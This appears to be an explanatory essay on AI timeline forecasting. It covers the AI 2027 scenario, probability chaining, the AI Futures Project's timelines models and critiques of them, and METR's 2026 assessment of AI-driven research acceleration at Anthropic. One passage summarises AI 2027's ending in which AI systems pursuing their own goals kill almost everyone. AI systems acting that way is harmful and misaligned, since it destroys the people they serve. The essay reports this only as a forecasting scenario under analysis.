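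AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the main disagreement is about AI research. The group expects AI systems to start improving themselves in a feedback loop within two to ten years, and it expects the resulting systems to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI company that automates its own research has to reorganise only itself, so the long delays of electrification are weak evidence about this step. The reply works only if the feedback loop is strong, and an analogy cannot show that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground with AI 2027 because the two sides make different assumptions about what causes what.

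Someone who expects sudden change can choose a different precedent, such as nuclear energy. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later.

| Precedent | What happened | Likely reason | How AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
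| Electric motors in factories | Gains two to four decades after first adoption | Owners had to redesign production | Software needs no new buildings |
| Calculators | Arithmetic automated, most other thinking not | Each device did a fixed set of operations | One training method works on many tasks |
| Atomic bomb | Working weapon within seven years of the key discovery | Physicists knew what to build and a government paid for it | No theory specifies what AGI requires |

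History alone does not determine which class AI belongs to. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* groups it with markets and bureaucracies, as a system that organises information across a whole society. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects to comparing AI with electricity and the internet because, it argues, AI is far more unknowable.

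The choice of which past technologies to compare AI to can determine the forecast. Suppose that technologies like electricity have a 10% chance of transforming the economy within ten years, and technologies in a faster class have a 70% chance. Using the same history, a forecaster who gives the slow class 80% weight and the faster class the rest gets an overall probability of 22%, while one who gives the slow class 40% weight gets 46%.

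Forecasters can make the choice of analogy less arbitrary by looking for the cause of each delay or sudden change and asking whether it also applies to AI. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive, so the relevant evidence is how much companies have to change before they benefit from AI, which will differ between industries. The atomic bomb is a poor guide to the date of AGI because physicists in the early 1940s could calculate roughly how much material they needed, while AI researchers have no comparable calculation.

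### Writing the future one year at a time

Scenario writers have to apply many of these arguments at once and decide how they interact. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could. He then assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued year by year to 2026. He pointed out that authors usually choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, but real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending.

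Kokotajlo based some of the steps on trends. For 2025, he assumed that better algorithms and cheaper computation would each have cut the cost of training a large model tenfold since 2020, so a training run that cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million. He took this mostly from Ajeya Cotra's work on biological anchors but assumed somewhat faster progress. He worked out other steps by asking what engineers would obviously try next. He told Collier that a model that predicts text leads to a chatbot, then to a chatbot that writes notes to itself while it works, and then to several models that check and call on one another.

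Kokotajlo wrote in such detail mainly because writing a possibility out can show that it is more or less plausible than it seemed, and because people who discuss the future in abstract terms often misunderstand one another. He thought events would quickly diverge from the story, but they stayed closer to it than he had expected. In *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged anyone who later criticised its errors to show him a scenario written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

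AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, uses the same method with more people and more research. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants act out decisions by governments and AI companies. Hundreds of people reviewed drafts, and the forecasting company FutureSearch made independent forecasts of some quantities.

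The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, AI assistance makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In early 2027, its systems come close to automating coding, and China steals one of them. The systems then take over AI research and by the end of the year become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and probably succeeds in making its systems safe.

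The authors said their account up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. After that, they expected the effect of AI on AI research to dominate. They thought the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from two and a half months to five years.

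Lifland told Filan that the team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the scenario. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast progress would go afterwards, came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The calculations therefore don't independently confirm the scenario's dates.

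A footnote on the front page of AI 2027, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, explains that the scenario shows roughly its authors' mode, the single most likely year for superhuman AI. Their medians were later, so they did not think superhuman AI was more likely than not by 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

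A writer who wants a realistic scenario cannot simply choose the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month, which means that in any given month it probably won't happen. But with four independent kinds of such event, a writer should expect about four events over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, and the chance of none is only 2%. A story with no surprises is therefore very unlikely, and so is any particular set of surprises.

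While writing the endings, the authors also tried to write a good outcome in which humanity had more than a few months to make AI safe, but they could not find political developments that seemed realistic enough. This difficulty is evidence about their beliefs more than about the world, but it shows other people which assumption to challenge.

The Centre for Future Generations instead wrote five scenarios that differ in the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, and gave each one two endings. Readers are less likely to mistake one of several scenarios for the prediction, but each scenario gets less detail. Some scenarios recommend policy rather than predict events. For example, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo describes his team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* as a proposal for what governments should do.

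### The conjunction problem

A story in which many things happen is less likely than any one of them. If a forecast needs five steps, each with a probability of 80%, and the steps are independent, the probability of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Each step looks likely, but the whole forecast is twice as likely to be wrong as right. With ten steps, the chance that it is right drops to 11%. Kokotajlo accepts the point and told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims.

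Lifland answers that the steps in AI 2027 are correlated. If AI systems fully automated coding within a year, that would suggest that automating coding took less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people had feared. The remaining steps to superintelligence would then be more likely to be easy too.

An invented example shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that AI progress is generally easy, in which case each of the five steps has a 98% chance. Otherwise it is hard, and each step has a 44% chance. The overall probability of any single step is still 80%:

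(2/3 × 0.98) + (1/3 × 0.44) = 0.80

But the probability of all five is now

(2/3 × 0.98⁵) + (1/3 × 0.44⁵) = 0.61

This is nearly twice the figure for independent steps. Each success is evidence that progress is easy, so after four successes the probability of the fifth rises from 80% to 97%.

Multiplying is still correct, as long as each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. People find this difficult because someone asked about the fifth step tends to picture today's world rather than one in which four surprising things have already happened. Many people are also reluctant to give a probability as high as 97%. As a result, dividing a forecast into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable.

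Correlation between the steps is a limited defence, because even a closely linked chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, which is 80% here. One step can also make another less likely. In AI 2027, for instance, visible progress in early 2027 leads governments to get involved, and a government could respond by slowing the research.

A scenario's defenders can also say that it represents a family of similar paths. Lifland recalls giving a probability of only about 10% or 20% to the AI systems' specific goals in the story. That makes the exact story improbable, but the date of superhuman AI does not depend on those goals, and it might not depend on the theft by China either. A fair test of a conclusion therefore multiplies the probabilities of only the steps it requires.

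There may also be more than one way to reach the same conclusion. If three independent routes each had a 33% chance of working, the probability that at least one worked would be 70%. But routes can share causes of failure, such as a chip shortage that could block all three, and this correlation lowers the probability that at least one works.

The appeal to a family of paths is useful only if the forecasters define the family in advance. Otherwise they can count any outcome with capable AI and worried governments as a success. The stated factor of five for the pace in 2027 helps, since it implies that progress from nearly automated research engineering to superhuman AI should take no more than about five years. That range is wide, but events could fall outside it.

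### Detail and false precision

Lunt's strongest complaint about AI 2027 is that its form makes it look better supported than it is. He examined one part of the 193 pages of accompanying research, the step from AI systems that outperform the best programmers to systems that outperform the best AI researchers. The research divides this step into four possibilities, assigns each a probability between 15% and 30%, and estimates how long each would take. Lunt found that these inputs were judgements based on little data. He suspects that people who know almost nothing about four options will give each about 25%.

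He compares the result to someone who claims to be highly uncertain about when they will die but names a particular second in 2073. He adds that averaging several forecasters' guesses does not remove the errors they share.

The authors can fairly answer that they never hid the role of judgement. The summary of AI 2027 calls the scenario their "best guess", which is close to the label Lunt wanted. But it also says that trend extrapolations, wargames and earlier forecasting successes informed the scenario, and a reader could easily conclude from this that data determined the dates. Lifland told Filan that critics had found real problems in the timelines model and that the team had changed it in response, but he rejected the broader claim that such exercises have little value.

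The AI 2027 team also offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives appeared, given how much attention AI 2027 received.

Publishing the numbers lets critics dispute specific estimates, as Lunt did with a particular 30%. He could not have done this with a general statement that progress will be fast. But when the inputs to an equation are judgements, the equation does not make them more accurate. Its output is also a judgement, and readers should give it the weight that the forecasters' track record and reasons deserve.

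The story's format is also a problem because it requires a specific month for every event. Lifland thinks the title led many readers to focus on 2027. Around the time of publication, his median for broadly superhuman AI was about 2031, down from an earlier estimate in the mid-2030s.

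## Models that turn trends into dates

Scenario writers choose the month of each event, while a timelines model calculates a date from a trend, the level that counts as reaching a milestone, and an estimate of how much AI systems speed up research along the way. The AI Futures Project has published two such models, one alongside AI 2027 in April 2025 and a replacement in December 2025. The inputs are partly guesses, as Lunt complained, but the calculations show which guesses affect the date most.

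### The AI 2027 timelines model

The first model predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must do coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding includes implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

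Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two methods. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder needed. Jurkovic put this at 1.5 months of work, while Lifland put it at ten years to allow for the ways METR's tasks are easier than real work. Their median estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance to exponential growth and a similar chance to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

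The forecasters preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It began with the date when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then extended the time horizon to well-specified coding projects of about half a month. Finally, it added time for the remaining gaps between such projects and real research engineering, such as the complexity of large codebases. The central estimates for these gaps totaled about two years.

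Both methods then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The program advanced one day at a time. If AI assistance had raised the pace of progress to 1.1 times normal, one calendar day counted as 1.1 days of progress, which slightly raised the pace for the next day. Without this step, Lifland's median for the second method was about four years later.

The program ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges. The probability of reaching the milestone by a given date was the share of simulations that had reached it by then. Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs gave medians of 2027 or 2028, while those of forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2032. Lifland's inputs produced a median of December 2028, but his personal median was 2030 because he expected the model to be missing some obstacles.

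### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique based on the model's code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

The total time stays below 10T no matter how many doublings there are. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table applies the formula to both forecasters' requirements. It also includes a test by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds.

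| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

Making the first AI system 60 billion times worse delays Lifland's milestone by 13 years on the exponential curve but only eight months on the superexponential one. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation with the nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

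The date therefore depended heavily on the growth rate's 10% figure, which the original program kept fixed in every superexponential run. Lifland and Jurkovic had supported the curve with METR's faster trend since 2024 and the intuition that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be easier than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal answered that a recent speed-up is equally compatible with many other curves that bend upwards, and fitted two of them to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

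titotal also ran the speed-up equation backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI assistance was 3% to 30%. Another problem was that the write-up presented an S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, while the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's 80% range for matching the best humans extended to January 2031, and the fitted curve's ended in early 2027. Even the chart that the team had shared on social media to show its prediction did not come from the simulation.

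Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the chart did not represent typical runs, promised to explain the RE-Bench dates more clearly, and dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. But they defended using judgement, because many important factors have no data and they thought a model that ignored those factors would be worse. They also replied that the case for each doubling taking less time than the last is stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years of work to 1,000 probably requires less new skill than going from one day to ten.

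Lifland had released a revised version before the critique appeared. It treated the 10% as uncertain and let the curve start bending at a later horizon in many runs. The two methods now gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 was still about 25% to 40%.

titotal's objection to the curve succeeds as an objection to the model's use of evidence. A forecast that hardly changes when its starting data are wrong by a factor of billions gets little support from those data. This doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and the authors said that even someone who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted the rest of the model would get a chance above 10% by the end of 2027.

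### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two methods with a single simulation that runs from today's systems to superintelligence. It also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up its human software engineers to keep. The simulation repeats five steps:

1. It multiplies training computation by software efficiency to get effective compute, its measure of how capable AI systems are.
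2. It uses effective compute to calculate what share of coding tasks AI can do, following an S-curve. People and AI systems then divide the coding work between them in the most productive way.
3. It combines coding labour with the computing power available for experiments to get the rate at which a company can run experiments.
4. It multiplies this rate by "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments that teach researchers a lot. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and the taste of AI systems improves as effective compute grows.
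5. It uses the result, called research effort, to calculate how much software efficiency improves. This raises effective compute for the next round.

An example with the model's default settings shows why step 2 matters. Suppose AI does half of all coding tasks at no cost, and all the engineers move to the other half. Coding labour then rises 2.8-fold. Adding workers in parallel brings diminishing returns, so the model takes the square root of this figure, making the gain equivalent to engineers working 1.7 times as fast. If AI does 90% of tasks, coding labour rises 32-fold, which is equivalent to engineers working 5.6 times as fast. Much of the gain comes late because the last tasks to be automated limit overall progress.

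The model also needs a value for how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In the first version, each forecaster chose a required 80% time horizon, which the model converted to effective compute using the past relationship between the two. Most of the model's sensitivity comes from this step, including the swing from 2028 to 2050 that Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has summarised the model, traced to the parameter for how fast doublings get easier.

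Suppose an Automated Coder is 12 doublings away and the first doubling takes four months. If the rest also take four months each, it arrives in 48 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 29 months, and if each takes 10% more, in 86. Moss's comparison of growth curves showed that METR's past measurements are not enough to determine which assumption is right.

### Extending the uplift trend

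In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI does not help at all, so they extend the trend in (uplift − 1):

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

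Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. These take 21 months and end in May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of his inputs.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
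| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The team based the values in the table on evidence that included a METR study, which found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, which implies that (uplift − 1) doubled every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

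If employees always overstate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, the estimated starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. But if that factor has grown as the tools improved, the estimated trend is too steep.

The advantage of using uplift as the anchor is that people disagree less about how much is required. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by under four months. Jurkovic and Lifland's time horizon requirements, 1.5 months and ten years, were more than six doublings apart, which is over two years at 4.5 months per doubling. The disadvantage is that uplift is much harder to measure than time horizons.

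The third anchor is revenue. In the team's data, the leading AI company's annualised revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model extends this relationship to the revenue each forecaster would expect from a company that had just built an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers, so it is a less direct measure of coding ability.

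Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three anchors gave him similar dates, since he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the model is the same after the anchor, so the agreement is better evidence that his beliefs are consistent than that they are correct. Unlike Kokotajlo, Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his inputs.

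### How the published dates have moved

The team has changed its milestones as well as its dates, so the rows of this table are not all directly comparable.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AGI for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
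| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

From the start, the authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, and the announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 largely because the model changed. According to the AI Futures Project, the new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in significant part because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. titotal had criticised the old model's treatment of these speed-ups. The pace of AI progress also contributed. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026), which reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, quoted Kokotajlo as saying progress seemed somewhat slower than in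 the scenario. Lifland's median moved less than the model's because he had already allowed for errors in the old model.

In April 2026 the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier, mostly because of new measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, added newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

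A rough calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time moved the forecast more than the lower requirement did. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about 12 doublings short of three working years. If every doubling takes the same time, cutting that time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the forecast forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by another six. Lifland's median also suggests this, since it moved about as far as Kokotajlo's although the update lists no change in Lifland's requirement. But part of the change in doubling time came from METR's new mix of tasks and from the team's reanalysis of old data, so new AI systems account for only some of it.

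The team also counted it as evidence that events were moving about 65% as fast as in AI 2027, though the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level.

The August 2026 changes were small and came mainly from the new anchors. Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their dates are conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Their earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none. The dates were still very uncertain. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

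### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the team revised its dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Five days earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a SAR arriving before 2029.

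The team converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). This would be a bigger change than employees working 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which faster workers do not increase. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%.

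Lifland and colleagues used several methods to calculate what this implied for the SAR:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend AI research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
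| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulation that does not match the new estimate. In the typical remaining simulation, AI systems already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and further automation soon followed. The date moved later when the team also required the speed-up in May to be 1.2-fold.

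Filtering is the right way to learn from a surprise if the model includes what caused the surprise. But if Anthropic sped up for a reason that the model leaves out, filtering will still attribute the speed-up to unusually strong feedback from AI, and the forecast date will be too early. The team explored several explanations for the model's failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

The first method is less vulnerable to this problem because it assumes no further acceleration. It still depends on the recent faster pace continuing and on a good estimate of AI research taste. The agreement between the rows is less convincing than it looks, since they all draw on evidence from inside one company.

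This shift came mainly from new evidence rather than a new model, and the team names METR's report as the biggest single source. But METR's estimate was wide, and it would not have been surprised by a true overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the acceleration was 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI was only about 1.2-fold, the figure the team used for May. Outsiders could not narrow the range because Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

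### Dissent from a 2027 date

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months before they did, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster internal progress. He also warns that when growth is exponential, a small change in the estimated acceleration can move a forecast date a long way.

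The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questions what caused the acceleration. Writing in November 2026 on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose progress became about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the two doublings do not make the combined frontier four times as fast as it was originally. Anthropic's speedup could be the same benefit from reasoning training, arriving a year later.

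If that is right, most of the 1.7-fold speed-up attributed to AI had another cause, and the filtered model is based on the wrong explanation. The extrapolation of research taste would be affected less, since a faster pace brings the date closer whatever caused it. A delayed benefit from reasoning training should make the trend line in 2027 steeper but straight, whereas strong feedback from AI should make it keep getting steeper.

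Naam objects to the measure of progress rather than to the explanation. He finds that the length of real tasks AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. If automating research requires success on tasks like these, a model calibrated to benchmarks will give dates that are too early.

### When feedback sustains itself

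A speed-up from AI does not necessarily lead to a runaway process. Better AI makes research faster, but each further improvement is usually harder to find. In the AI Futures Model, software efficiency *S* follows

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder. With a constant research effort, growth slows down as *S* rises. Now suppose AI does the research, and research effort grows in proportion to S^m. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), and there are three cases. If *m* is greater than β, each doubling is faster than the last. If they are equal, doublings take constant time. If *m* is smaller, each doubling is slower than the last.

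Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take 35 months with an *m* of 1.2, five years with an *m* of 1, and ten years with an *m* of 0.8. With an *m* of 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 46 months, so it must stop applying before then. Forecasters call such a process a software-only singularity because it needs no growth in computing power.

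The AI Futures Model includes a version in which improvements in research taste alone are enough to sustain the process. According to Kwa, Lifland's inputs for the model's first release gave this a 38% chance. Many runs without it still reached superintelligence fairly quickly, and the median run took five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up software progress a great deal if computing power keeps growing. In the long run, software then improves at a steady rate, β/(β − *m*) times the rate without feedback. With a β of 1, an *m* of 0.5 doubles the rate and an *m* of 0.8 multiplies it by five. A forecaster can therefore reject the software-only singularity and still expect very fast progress for as long as companies keep adding chips.

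Kwa also built a simpler timelines model, which METR published in early 2026. It has eight parameters instead of 33, and it leaves out research taste and full automation. In his model,

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ, which are below 1, represent diminishing returns to labour and computing power. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the researchers can all work on the remaining 10%, which is like having ten times as many researchers. With an α of 0.5, this makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The last few percent matter most, because going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by ten again.

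The automated share, *f*, follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Once AI does most tasks, 1/(1 − *f*) rises in proportion to S^v, where *v* measures how quickly automation spreads. The feedback then sustains itself if α × v is greater than β. Even with deliberately conservative assumptions, which delayed automation, Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research was late 2032.

In these formulas, research is continuous and every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a company has to run experiments and train a new model before it can use a better algorithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such delays make runaway growth harder. The AI Futures Project added training time to its own forecasting model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

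A single measurement of the speed-up cannot show whether feedback is strong enough, because that depends on how much research effort increases with each gain in software efficiency and how much harder the next gain is. The AI Futures Project used two figures for Anthropic, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, which imply that (speed-up − 1) doubled about every three months. But the company could also have added chips and staff over those six months. To estimate *m* and β, researchers would need to know how much of each gain came from AI and how much from those additions.

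## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies hold records that could show how much progress comes from AI and how much from more chips and staff. Outsiders got a partial look at this information in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at the tasks company researchers give them.

The fastest forecasts depend heavily on measurements from inside AI companies because they assume AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating that research produces many years of progress in months. Benchmarks can show that agents have some of the necessary skills, but Lee points out that real projects also have changing goals and colleagues who disagree about whether a result is good.

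### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

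Using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR mentions two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or its competitors may tune their models more heavily to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores may better reflect real ability.

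Part of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier given an acceleration factor of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

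Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's index, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. METR warns that AECI measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's overall conclusion, that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, therefore applies only to well-specified tasks.

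Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. Even if he is right, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

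METR's access gave the public a clearer picture of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that the speedup was considerable, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models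 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Attributing the faster progress to AI

A company's progress can speed up because it hires faster, buys more chips, adopts a new training method, copies its competitors' discoveries, or gets more help from AI. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year covered by the figure of 1.9. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards.

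METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in staff, data or computing power for experiments, rather than AI, could still explain it. METR also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace.

The economists Imas and Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of a company's research resources, divided by a difficulty that rises as the easy improvements run out. In a normal year resources double, which would raise the pace by 41%, but difficulty rises just enough to cancel the gain. If resources quadruple one year and difficulty rises as usual, the pace increases by 41% without help from AI. On a logarithmic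 scale, that is more than half of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

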